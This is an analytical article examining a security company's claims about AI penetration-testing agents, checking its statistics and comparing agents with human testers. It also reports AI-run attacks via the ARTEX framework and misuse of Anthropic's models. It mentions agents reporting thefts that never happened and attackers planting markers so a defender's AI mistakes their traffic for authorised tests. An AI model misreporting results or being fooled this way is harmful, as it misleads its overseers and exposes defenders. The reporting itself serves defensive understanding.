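Practice applications are small, and companies that sell testing agents like to point to much larger exercises. Armadin (2026), one of Hadrian's American rivals, described a three-day attack on an unnamed institution, carried out with its consent. TENEX.ai, a security monitoring company, defended the institution. Armadin launched 26,000 agents against more than 25,000 services. The agents carried out 17 million actions and produced 238 findings, which Armadin combined into 38 validated attack paths, meaning sequences of steps that it had shown would work.

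The agents worked at an impressive scale, averaging about 66 actions a second for three days, which no human team could match. They also started without privileged access or source code, and the organisation they tested had a well-funded defence.

The 17 million actions measure effort, and the 38 attack paths are only the ones that Armadin found. The press release doesn't include the total number of attack paths at the institution, so readers can't calculate what share the agents found. It would be 84% if there were 45 paths and 19% if there were 200.

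A second, separate test would help estimate the total number of attack paths. Suppose a human team had tested the same systems and found 20 paths, including 15 of Armadin's 38. The agents would have found three quarters of the paths the human team found. If they found the same share of all paths, the total would be about 38 ÷ 0.75, or 51. If only five paths overlapped, the estimate would be 152. Both estimates would probably be too low, because people and agents tend to find the same easy paths.

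Armadin reports no such comparison. It estimates in its press release that the defenders' investigation would have taken people 2,400 hours, but that figure doesn't show how human attackers would have performed.

### Which flaws each finds better

Agents do best on tests that need a lot of patient checking. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and assigned one to every promising lead. The professional who came third noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it, and others reported it. In the wholesaler's shop, an agent can run the same permission check on every page that displays a customer's data, while a person with a week would probably check only a sample.

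Agents are also well suited to finding known flaws and fairly simple mistakes. In an older comparison on prepared challenges, XBOW, which also sells a testing agent, found that its agent beat every human on the easy and medium challenges, but the best human won on the hardest. XBOW argues that most real flaws resemble the easier challenges. That is plausible, though a customer may care most about the flaws that don't.

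XBOW's agent has also competed outside prepared exercises, on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It reached the top of the US leaderboard after submitting 285 flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Working on many companies' systems at once helps a tester climb the leaderboard, so the ranking is better evidence of productivity than of thoroughness on any one system. XBOW also used conventional software, rather than a language model, to confirm the findings.

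Human testers are better at building on a first success. The best professionals in the ARTEMIS study used one break-in to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit the flaw and move on. People also have an advantage when the owner's intent determines whether something is a flaw. If the wholesaler gives a discount to bicycle clubs, a tester can phone and ask whether a club of one person should qualify.

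ARTEMIS's clearest weakness was with graphical interfaces, but human testers will probably lose this advantage first. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can operate a computer screen to overcome much of the weakness, and Nova already signs up for accounts on the sites it tests.

Cobalt's 2026 comparison of its agents with human-led tests on business applications is the most relevant to the wholesaler. Each found flaws the other missed, and Cobalt concluded that customers should use both. HackerOne draws the same conclusion from the ARTEMIS study. Both companies sell human testing as well as AI, so they benefit from that conclusion, and Cobalt's article doesn't include the number of flaws each side found. Still, Cobalt's finding fits the ARTEMIS results, in which even the professionals mostly found different flaws from one another.

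All these comparisons reward finding flaws, but a good tester also has to avoid breaking the customer's systems. An agent that found more flaws than the March testers but took the shop offline for a day would be a poor replacement. Ho, at Stanford, has built a small benchmark that scores finding flaws and avoiding damage separately.

On this evidence, the Italian wording is reasonable for the best agents of Nova's kind, and "beyond" is fair for their speed and how many things they can try. It is still unknown whether Nova finds more of an application's flaws than a good human team does. Hadrian could find out by having both test the same ten applications and publishing how many flaws each found and how many both found.

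## What stands behind the announcement's figures

Hadrian's October announcement contains seven statistics besides the sums of money. Four describe the problem the company wants to solve. According to Hadrian, 87% of organisations still run manual pentests, more than 70% of security teams struggle to determine which exposures are exploitable, only 0.47% of vulnerability scanner findings prove exploitable, and 99.5% of alerts therefore need no action. The other three are results for customers: ten times greater visibility of critical exposures, problems resolved 80% faster, and five times the return on investment of manual pentesting. Hadrian names no source for any of the seven.

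The figures about the problem match those in Hadrian's *Offensive Security Benchmark Report* (2026). The report combines Hadrian's autumn 2025 survey of 34 senior security leaders with data its own platform collected from more than 300 organisations during the year. The 87% and the 70% come from the survey, and the 0.47% comes from the platform data.

### What 34 security leaders answered

The 87% is the share of organisations that use manual penetration tests at all. In the same list, 93% use vulnerability scanners, 73% have an internal red team (employees who attack their own company to test its defences) and 40% use automated penetration tests. At least 27% must use both manual and automated tests, because the two shares add up to 127%. A company that tests its systems with software every day and hires human testers once a year belongs to the 87%, so the figure can't show that security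 teams are "years behind", as Hadrian claims in the announcement.

Hadrian itself advises customers to keep some manual tests, though not consistently. On its agentic pentesting page, Hadrian answers "largely yes" to whether such tests replace manual testers for applications.

Alex Wells, Hadrian's head of product marketing, gave a more useful figure in a webinar about the report. Two-thirds of organisations that run manual tests do so no more than once a quarter, according to Hadrian's *In their own words* (2026). This figure directly measures long gaps between tests, which are a weakness.

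The percentages also don't fit a survey of 34 people. The share who used manual tests couldn't be 87%, because 29 people would be 85% and 30 would be 88%.

| Measure | Hadrian's figure | Nearest possible results from 34 people | Number of people if 15 answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability scanners | 93% | 91% or 94% | 14 |
| Manual penetration tests | 87% | 85% or 88% | 13 |
| Internal red team | 73% | 71% or 74% | 11 |
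| Automated penetration tests | 40% | 38% or 41% | 6 |

Of the group sizes up to 34, only 15 and 30 fit all four percentages. Hadrian doesn't state how many people answered each question, so the smaller base is an inference. A rounding mistake or weighting could also explain the mismatch.

Another page of the report supports the inference. According to its text, 67% of organisations judge their exposure management programmes by the coverage gaps they find, and 53% by their average time to fix a flaw. The chart beside it shows 50.0% and 44.1% for the same measures. The chart's figures are 17 and 15 people out of 34, while the text's figures fit 10 and 8 out of 15.

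Perhaps someone wrote the text when 15 people had answered and made the chart after all 34 had. The counts allow this, since 10 can grow to 17 and 8 to 15. This explanation would also rule out a base of 30, because 20 answers out of 30 can't shrink to 17. But it doesn't explain the report's most striking survey result, that 95% of leaders are dissatisfied with their ability to prioritise repairs, which fits only a base of 19 to 22 people.

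There are other signs of hasty editing. Hadrian attributes the "growth" in domain name system problems to companies' use of several cloud providers, but these problems fell from 26% to 23% of verified exposures. In September, Hadrian's *Six Months Later* (2026) repeated the 67% figure from the text without mentioning the chart.

If 13 out of 15 organisations use manual tests, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for small samples, runs from about 62% to 96%. For 26 out of 30, it runs from 70% to 95%. Both calculations assume that Hadrian picked its respondents at random, but the company doesn't explain how it found them. People who answer a security company's questions may be more interested in testing than most. *More than two thirds of security teams struggle to keep up* (2026), Hadrian's press release about the report, calls the same 34 people a "focus group", a term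 that usually means a guided discussion.

Larger surveys suggest that Hadrian's figures for tools are roughly right. *Horizon3.ai Releases 2025 Cybersecurity Insights Report* (2025) reports that 98% of organisations in a survey of nearly 800 people used vulnerability scanning. Pentera's *The State of Pentesting 2025* (2025) reports that 55% of enterprises use software-based testing tools, compared with Hadrian's figure of 40%, though Pentera sells such tools and may define them more broadly.

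Hadrian could easily publish the number of answers behind each percentage. Synack (2026), which also sells security testing, states that all its percentages come from 97 respondents. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses and gives the number of respondents under each chart, even for a group of only 50 finance and insurance firms.

The meaning of "more than 70%" also varies. In the benchmark report, it is the share of leaders who struggle to determine which exposures are exploitable. In the February press release, Hadrian instead wrote that 70% of organisations struggle to keep up with fixing the growing number of vulnerabilities. The bicycle-parts wholesaler could know which flaws are exploitable but have too few people to fix them, or it could have plenty of people working on the wrong flaws. Hadrian's software would help much more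 in the second case.

Leaders may also overestimate how well their teams fix flaws. In a survey of 450 people for the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. If the leaders Hadrian surveyed are similarly optimistic, the share of teams that struggle could be well above 70%.

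### How Hadrian counted the 0.47%

A share of 0.47% means that 47 out of every 10,000 scanner findings were exploitable. Hadrian hasn't published the number of exploitable findings or the total number of findings. It also hasn't named the scanners or said whether it ran them itself or got the results from customers. Hadrian writes in the report's methodology that only verified, exploit-tested risks entered the analysis, but this doesn't describe the findings that weren't exploitable, which make up most of the total.

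The exploitable share depends on what the total includes, because scanners can also report minor observations, such as the version of a program that a server runs. Suppose a scan of the wholesaler's systems produces 400 warnings about possible flaws and 600 such observations, and two of the possible flaws are exploitable. Those two are 0.5% of the warnings but 0.2% of everything in the scan.

Hadrian calls the 0.47% an average, which could be calculated in more than one way. If a bank had 100,000 findings, 100 of them exploitable, and a small manufacturer had 1,000, 20 of them exploitable, their rates would be 0.1% and 2%, which average 1.05%. Pooling all the findings instead would give 120 out of 101,000, or 0.12%. The first figure is almost nine times the second.

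Hadrian also decided which findings were exploitable. A successful attack is strong evidence that a flaw is exploitable, but an attack may fail only because the attacker lacked skill. At a university, the ARTEMIS agent missed several flaws that human testers had exploited, then found them when given hints. If Hadrian confirmed only half the exploitable findings and dismissed the rest, the true share of exploitable findings would be 0.94%.

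A low figure is still plausible. A scanner can correctly identify an outdated program without knowing whether an attacker could reach the faulty part, and across hundreds of organisations most such findings may well not be exploitable. Hadrian said in September that the 0.47% comes from its own dataset and isn't a universal false-positive rate for scanners, but it left this caveat out of the October announcement.

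### Ten thousand findings and one good check

When so few findings are exploitable, even an accurate check will produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 scanner findings, 47 of them exploitable, and checks each one with software that recognises 95% of the exploitable findings and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as exploitable. The software will correctly flag about 45 findings and raise about 100 false alarms.

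| | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scanner findings | 47 | 9,953 | 10,000 |
| Findings the check passes | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Findings the check rejects | 2 | 9,853 | 9,855 |

More than two-thirds of the findings that pass the check are false alarms. The check wrongly passes only 1% of unexploitable findings, but these outnumber exploitable ones by more than 200 to 1.

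The check is still very useful, even if its false-positive rate is not zero. Hadrian says on its website that investigating an alert without its product takes 25 minutes on average. At that rate, investigating all 10,000 findings would take about 4,170 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work, while the 145 would take 60 hours.

To bring false alarms close to zero, so that 99% of the findings a customer received were real, the software could wrongly pass only about one unexploitable finding in 22,000. A human reviewer makes this easier. If one of Hadrian's engineers caught 95 of the 100 false alarms and kept all 45 real findings, the customer would receive 50 findings, five of them false.

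Hadrian's agents attack the system and keep the evidence, which should keep false alarms far below 1%. But agents can misread evidence. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a conference talk for Hadrian's competitor XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) warned that agents can still report false positives when they can run commands to confirm a flaw. *ATOBench* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the system under attack returns deceptive responses. Across 450 test runs, the researchers found that an agent could keep working without properly verifying anything. Few customers would deceive their own testers on purpose, but some companies run decoy systems to catch intruders.

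Validation can also throw away real flaws. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) studied agents that filter warnings from software that analyses source code. The best combination of agent and model dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%) in a standard set of test programs as false positives. It did very well on some classic flaws, missing only about 1% of those that let an attacker insert text into a database command. With less obvious flaws, it sometimes assumed the program had protections that didn't exist.

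A check with a 22% miss rate would miss about ten of the 47 exploitable findings among the 10,000. Hadrian hasn't published the miss rate for Atlas and Nova, which could be much higher or lower because they attack running systems instead of reading code.

### From "not exploitable" to "no action"

Hadrian concludes in the announcement that 99.5% of alerts need no action because only 0.47% of findings proved exploitable. This conclusion treats two different kinds of finding as the same.

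A scanner might report a flaw in a component that the wholesaler's web shop doesn't contain. That is a false positive, and the IT manager can close it. The scanner might also report that the mail server runs an old program with a known flaw. The program does have the flaw, but a firewall blocks outside access to it, so an attack from the internet fails.

Hadrian's *Adversarial Exposure Validation* explains that the company "deprioritizes" findings like the one on the mail server. That is sensible if the IT manager has more urgent work, but she should still update the program, because someone could change the firewall next month. Atlas is designed to test again after such changes and might catch this one. It would help less against an attacker who had got behind the firewall by taking over an employee's laptop, because it tests from outside.

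Greg Olmstead of Nubelo Engineering, the guest in Hadrian's webinar, was more careful than the announcement. He suggested the words "deprioritize" or "re-evaluate" for lower-priority findings, rather than telling people to stop looking at them. He also considered a false negative, a real flaw that the check dismisses, worse than a false positive.

Not all the findings that Hadrian's tests confirm are urgent. About 3% of the verified exposures in the benchmark report were critical and 7% were high severity, while most of the rest were medium or low. If the 47 exploitable findings followed the same pattern, one or two would be critical and three or four would be high.

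### Zero, 99.4% and 99.5%

Hadrian has turned the 0.47% into a claim about its product's accuracy. In its March announcement of Nova, Hadrian (2026) said its products "cut through 99.5% of false positives". Help Net Security's *Hadrian unveils Nova, enabling continuous, AI-powered offensive security testing* (2026) repeated the claim as "eliminates 99.5% of false positives".

The benchmark report does not support the launch claim that Hadrian removes 99.5% of false positives. In the report, 99.5% is the share of scanner findings that are not exploitable. If Hadrian removed 99.5% of the 9,953 unexploitable findings in the example, about 50 would remain, so the customer would receive more false alarms than real flaws even if all 47 real ones got through. Hadrian presumably didn't mean this, since it also advertises zero false positives.

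Hadrian promises "human-reviewed, zero false positives" on Nova's product page, and its *Atlas* answers "No" to the question of whether customers get false positives. In the webinar, however, Wells said only that the company was "targeting" zero. That target is believable, and human review should help to meet it. To show that it had reached zero, Hadrian would have to publish how many findings it delivered, how many of them customers disputed, and who settled the disputes.

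Hadrian also claims, on its exposure validation page, that it eliminates 99.4% of alert noise. This figure probably comes from a statistic on its website that a weekly scan of 1,000 assets produces an average of six verified exposures, because subtracting six from 1,000 leaves 994, or 99.4%. But a scanner may report no problems on one server and 30 on another, so the number of assets doesn't show how many alerts there were, and the calculation doesn't measure how much noise Hadrian removes.

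### Ten times the visibility

The earliest dated source for the tenfold claim is an August 2025 press release, in which Hadrian (2025) wrote that its agents gave security teams "up to" 10 times greater visibility into critical risks. Fischer left out "up to" in the same release, and the October announcement also omits it. This changes the claim substantially, because "up to 10 times" would still be true if one customer saw a tenfold improvement and 99 saw none.

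Hadrian didn't publish a starting point, the number of customers it measured, or a definition of visibility. The press release's only example is the passport that Hadrian's agents found in an open folder. Hadrian also uses the same number with different meanings. *Your biggest security risk?* applies it to critical assets, while *Cloud Exposure Visibility and Control* credits it to insight into cloud exposures.

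Finding forgotten systems cannot explain a tenfold gain for a typical customer. Hadrian has cited an estimate that IT staff are unaware of 30% to 40% of their company's attack surface. A company that knew 60% of its systems and learned about the rest would see 1.7 times as many as before. To see ten times as many, it would have to start out knowing only a tenth of them.

The rest of the gain would have to come from finding more critical flaws on each system. That is possible, especially if the customer previously tested only one application a year and Hadrian now tests everything continuously. But in that case, much of the gain would come from testing more systems more often, which another company's product could also do.

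Small numbers make the ratio even less reliable. If 1,000 assets produce six verified exposures and 3% of those are critical, there is about one critical exposure for every 5,500 assets, so many customers would have only a handful. A customer that went from one critical exposure to ten would show a tenfold increase, but if it had started with zero, there would be no meaningful ratio.

### 80% faster

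The 80% figure is older than Nova and is unlikely to have come from measuring Nova's customers. It appeared in the launch announcement on 24 March 2026, when Nova had only just gone on sale, and Hadrian also uses it in *The Hacker Perspective*, a data sheet that mentions neither Nova nor Atlas. Hadrian nevertheless lists "80% faster time to resolution" as a key fact about Nova in its entry for the it-sa trade fair in Nuremberg.

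Like the tenfold claim, the 80% figure changes meaning between Hadrian's sources. For Atlas, Hadrian lists an 80% reduction in the average time to remediate, or fix, a flaw. Hadrian's *Threat Exposure Management* applies the figure to the average time to respond, and *Stay Ahead of Threats* gives "up to 80%" for detection, validation and remediation together. If the wholesaler's IT manager opens an alert within an hour and her developers fix the flaw three weeks later, the response was quick but the remediation was slow.

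As a rough check, Hadrian's benchmark report gives a median repair time of four days for critical exposures on its platform, but a mean of 64. A few neglected flaws can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, if a company fixes nine flaws in four days each and leaves a tenth open for 604 days, the median is four days and the mean is 64.

If Hadrian had already helped these organisations cut their repair times by 80%, their earlier times must have been five times as long. For critical exposures, the median would have been 20 days, which is believable, and the mean about 320 days. For high-severity exposures, which now have a mean of 139 days, the earlier mean would have been nearly two years. An 80% cut in the median is therefore easier to believe than one in the mean, but Hadrian specifically claims a cut in the mean on several pages.

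A comparison with other companies wouldn't settle the matter. Hadrian's benchmark report cites Verizon's median of about 38 days for fully fixing vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Hadrian's median of four days for critical exposures is 89% shorter than that, but its mean of 64 days is 68% longer, and the two companies measured different flaws. In the webinar, Wells wrongly attributed the 38 days to Hadrian's own scanning.

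Proof that a flaw is exploitable probably speeds up repairs, because developers have less reason to argue about it, but it isn't always enough. Hadrian had verified every exposure in this dataset, and the slowest tenth of the high-severity ones still took about 529 days or more to fix.

*SHV Energy improves operational efficiency with Hadrian's continuous threat exposure management*, a case study of an energy distributor, gives a more concrete result, an average saving of 40 hours a week for the company's security team. The result comes from a single customer that agreed to appear in Hadrian's marketing, but the customer is named and the saving is measured in hours.

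### Five times the return

Hadrian's trade-fair entry for Nova also lists "5x ROI compared to manual pentesting" and 100 hours of human effort saved, with no calculation for either. In a July post on the return from agentic pentesting, Hadrian recommends that customers consider the price of the test, the wait for results, retests, staff time, delayed releases and the quality of repairs, but it doesn't put numbers on these or arrive at a fivefold return.

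Return on investment normally means the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. Suppose a manual test costs the wholesaler $15,000 and saves it $30,000, a return of 100%. Nova's return would then have to be 500%, so a Nova test at the entry price of €1,250 (about $1,400) would have to save about $8,400. To support the claim, Hadrian would need to estimate the value of the flaws that Nova and human testers each find, but it hasn't even published how many each finds.

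The published prices don't give a ratio of five either. Invicti, another security vendor, puts the average manual test at about $18,300, or 13 times Nova's entry price. Hadrian says a manual test costs $15,000 to $50,000 or more, about 11 to 36 times the entry price.

Hadrian's entry price, however, covers a test of only one feature, flow or release change, while a $15,000 manual engagement may cover a whole application. If the wholesaler's shop had ten features, testing each separately would cost $14,000 before any discount, almost as much as the cheapest manual test.

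A full Nova test would be a fairer comparison, but Hadrian doesn't publish its price. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Nova includes free retests, which a manual tester may charge for, while human testers can also test the internal network if the contract covers it. If the wholesaler's auditor still insists on the March test, Nova is an additional expense that the wholesaler has to justify by the flaws Nova finds during the rest of the year.

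## AI-run attacks and the case for more testing

Hadrian argues in its October announcement that attackers "now move at machine speed" while many security teams are years behind. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that criminals and state-linked groups had used Anthropic's models to automate whole attacks and write exploits for zero-days. Hadrian doesn't give a title, but the description fits Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, almost four weeks before the announcement.

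### What Anthropic disclosed

The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers started with one stolen token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

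A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched for new flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic also described an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and linked it to the Russian state.

Hadrian's one-sentence summary is fair but omits that humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic also warned that these cases were not typical misuse, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that the company gave no broader figures on scale. Anthropic (2026) had earlier analyzed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but included only those with enough detail to study. The disclosure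 therefore proves that such attacks happen, but not how likely one is to hit a company like the bicycle-parts wholesaler.

None of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for hacking. This may be because the safeguards on those models worked, but it also means older, cheaper models were good enough for the attacks.

### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

Stronger evidence for Hadrian's argument appeared after the announcement, and most of it involves ARTEX, the framework behind the WorkOS incident. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 released ARTEX on 26 July 2026 as a free tool for authorised testing. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

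On 7 October, the day after Hadrian announced its round, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used ARTEX to break into South Korean financial firms. Two of the firms, both banks, reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). ARTEX's author denied involvement and withdrew the code, but Help Net Security reported that other users had already made more than 12,000 copies of the project.

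Ten days later a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX. In 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

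It is less clear how many of the 200 attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had got in and continued its attack at nine organisations. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%.

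CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from better recognition, since ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, and investigators had learned to look for it by October.

Google's researchers counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. If zero-days occurred independently at the 2025 rate, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 30,000 months, so chance is a poor explanation. AI is a plausible cause, but the count can't show how much of the rise is due to it. Vulnerability disclosures also nearly doubled between January and August, and defenders were using AI to find flaws too.

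The same researchers found a server on which AI agents turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them without human involvement, the first such case they had seen. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX against finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors since at least August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). On 25 November Microsoft named four Chinese-linked groups and two North Korean ones that had adopted ARTEX, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported.

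### Four hundred thousand messages and no money

Google's researchers consider the current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective. Rohit Nambiar, who worked on Google's analysis, told iTnews that the activity was a "warning shot" by low-skilled attackers. He also said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, but Google's discovery of the server has made that statement partly out of date. ARTEX speeds up existing attack techniques, and Microsoft found no new ones in it. It also makes so much noise that defenders have a good chance of noticing.

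The best view from the attackers' side comes from the security company Check Point, which found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally left their databases open to the internet. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, an operator set 292 objectives and left the agents to work alone. They exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings, about one per 1,740 messages, and the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a system had returned a "success" response, even though the attacker's wallet was still empty. ARTEMIS made much the same mistake on the university network.

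The campaign's failure is reassuring about the agents' abilities, but an attack that makes no money can still do its victim considerable damage. The agents found serious flaws and exposed databases, and one altered a cryptocurrency company's files before someone restored the originals.

The failed campaign was also very cheap. IT-Online reports that another operator's agents stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, three of which passed every check that they would work. Check Point estimated that the model costs for that operation, which used about 36 billion tokens, were $700 to $1,500. The failed campaign used 167.5 million tokens. At the same price per token, it would have cost between $3 and $7, so its operator could afford to fail many more times.

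Lower costs make more companies worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to make $5,000 from one in fifty companies of the wholesaler's size, or an average of $100 per attempt. Paying a skilled person $400 to spend a day on each company would lose money, but an agent that costs $5 per attempt would be profitable even if it succeeded only a quarter as often. The wholesaler's old trial shop may have survived for two years partly because nobody thought it was worth a day's work.

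CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Check Point all sell security products, so they benefit when companies take these attacks seriously. But their accounts agree fairly well on the main points, including the agents' shortcomings.

### Does faster attacking call for faster testing?

"Machine speed" can refer either to how quickly attackers find a new way in or to how quickly they move once they are inside.

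Frequent testing helps a company find a way in before attackers do. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at flaws for which someone had published working attack code. In the first half of the year, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release. A yearly penetration test is far too infrequent for that, and even a weekly one would usually be late. The figure covers only attacks that CrowdStrike saw, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit 88% of such flaws. Nor does it mean that the wholesaler has two days to fix every bug in its shop, since a flaw that exists only in the wholesaler's own code has no published attack code.

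For well-known flaws, an accurate inventory of what a company owns is often most useful. If the wholesaler knows that its mail server runs the affected program, it can install the patch without waiting for a test to prove that an attack works. Atlas keeps such an inventory, so this is still a reason to buy it, though more for the inventory than for its agents' hacking skills.

Faster testing does little once an attacker is inside. The FBI described intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Stopping an intrusion at that stage requires software that detects the attacker and a person or system authorized to cut off access. Hadrian's products look for weaknesses before an attack and don't detect or remove intruders.

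The Cloud Security Alliance published a briefing on ARTEX and similar tools on 25 November. It drew on an emergency session with more than 800 security chiefs, researchers and others, some of whom had already been attacked. As Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains, the briefing asks company boards to approve types of emergency action in advance, because having a person approve each one would take too long. It also recommends decoys, and in one research setting, diverting ARTEX to an isolated copy of the system cut successful compromises from 50% to zero.

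The briefing supports Hadrian's general idea, recommending that companies test themselves with a vetted framework in an isolated environment. ARTEX is one of the candidates. But the briefing's first instructions are simpler: secure the entry points of the three most critical applications, look for leaked keys, and take unnecessary services offline. Switching off the trial shop would immediately protect the wholesaler from that route without any testing.

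### Which ways in would Hadrian's products catch?

The security chiefs reported four main entry routes for attackers. The table compares these routes with what Hadrian says Atlas and Nova examine. The assessments are inferred from the products' design, since nobody has published a test of either product against these attacks.

| Way in | Atlas | Nova |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten or newly acquired systems | Likely to find many of them | Only if the customer picks one as a target |
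| Sign-up and password-reset pages | Could find the page and some known flaws | A good chance, if the test includes those pages |
| Keys leaked in public code | Unlikely, unless the key also appears on a system it scans | Unlikely |
| Third-party flaws | Likely for known flaws in software the customer runs, but not for a supplier's systems | Sometimes, within the application it tests |

Atlas is best suited to finding forgotten systems, such as the internal tool that WorkOS left open to the internet. Systems from acquired companies are harder because Atlas first has to identify them as the customer's.

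Nova is well suited to testing sign-up and password-reset pages. A Micro Nova test would be enough to check whether one user can reset another's password. Atlas is less likely to test these pages in such detail because it has to cover everything.

Leaked keys are the biggest gap. If the wholesaler's contractor accidentally published a cloud key with some code on GitHub, an attacker could log in with it even if every page of the shop were secure. Hadrian's *Agentic AI* lists services that detect infections by password-stealing malware, cloud exposures and misconfigured domain names. It doesn't list one that searches public code. Atlas's agents can use passwords they find in open folders on a customer's systems, as Meinke's example showed, but GitHub isn't one of those systems.

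This gap matters because attackers seek leaked credentials more actively than anything else, according to GitGuardian, which sells software to find them. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Microsoft reported a case in which an attacker's agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions in Anthropic's disclosure also began with stolen credentials.

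Whether Hadrian can test for a third-party flaw depends on where the flawed software runs. If the wholesaler runs a vulnerable shop program on its own server, Atlas may be able to identify and test it within hours. But Hadrian has no permission to test the systems of the company that stores the wholesaler's customer records, so it can't look for flaws that criminals could use to break in there. The 200 customers of the supplier in Anthropic's report would have had the same problem.

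Some attacks start with a deceptive phone call rather than a technical flaw. CrowdStrike found that these intrusions doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026). Neither product would stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

Some attackers plant markers in their traffic so that a defender's AI will classify it as an authorised test. This trick is more likely to work against a company that hires real testing agents every week, so the company needs a reliable way to recognise its own tests.

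### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

A flaw stays open until someone fixes it, and testing more often shortens only the time before discovery. The table adds Hadrian's median (four days) and mean (64 days) repair times for critical exposures to the average wait before discovery, assuming that flaws appear at random times and that each test finds them.

| Time between tests | Average wait for discovery | Days open if repair takes 4 days | Days open if repair takes 64 days |
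| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year | 183 days | 187 | 247 |
| Three months | 46 days | 50 | 110 |
| A week | 3.5 days | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| A day | 0.5 days | 4.5 | 64.5 |

Even for a company that takes 64 days to make a repair, moving from yearly to weekly tests cuts the total by 73%. Moving from weekly to daily tests then cuts it by only another 4%, compared with 40% for a company that repairs everything in four days. Hadrian is right that a year is too long to wait, but the benefit of testing at machine speed depends on how quickly the customer can make repairs.

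At least half of the critical exposures in Hadrian's data stayed open for four days or more, while most of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed took place within 48 hours. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured from different events, but an alert within an hour is not enough if the repair takes days.

The few slowest repairs matter most. In the earlier example of nine flaws fixed in four days each and a tenth left open for 604 days, the tenth accounts for 94% of the total exposure. Finding all ten flaws a day earlier would cut the total by ten days, while fixing the tenth within a month would cut it by 574.

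Some repairs go undone for years even though they are easy. Cancelling a leaked key often takes minutes, yet about 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked four years later. Better detection would help if the owners never learned about the leaks, but the reason may instead be that nobody knew which programs would stop working without the keys.

Repairs can also be slow because a company has too few people to make them. If the wholesaler's developers can fix six flaws a month and continuous testing finds ten, 48 will be waiting after a year, however quickly the software reports them. Proof of which flaws are exploitable would help the developers choose which six to fix. This is a better argument for Hadrian's products than speed, and it explains why the Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to count the fixes they deploy instead of the findings they log.

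A partial repair may last only a few hours. The briefing describes organisations that cleaned up part of a break-in, after which the attackers' agents recreated deleted accounts and returned through a second flaw. Nova's free retests could show that a repair had failed, and Atlas might find the second flaw if it is visible from the internet. A company would need other tools or an incident response team to remove accounts the intruder had already created inside its systems.

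## Competitors, prices and the revenue the investors expect

The seven companies in the table raised about $950 million in 2026 to sell security testing by AI agents. Hadrian's $40 million is about 4% of that.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | What its agents test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armadin | March | $189.9 million | Unknown | Whole organisations, from the internet inwards |
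| XBOW | March, extended later | $120 million, then $35 million | Over $1 billion | Applications |
| RunSybil | March | $40 million | Undisclosed | Live applications |
| Escape | March | $18 million | Unknown | Live applications and the attack surface around them |
| Horizon3 | August | $250 million | Over $2 billion | Live networks |
| Armadin | October | $255.5 million | Over $2.5 billion | As in March |
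| Fleuret AI | October | €4 million | Unknown | Systems that companies now test once in a while |
| Hadrian | October | $40 million | Undisclosed | The external attack surface and web applications |

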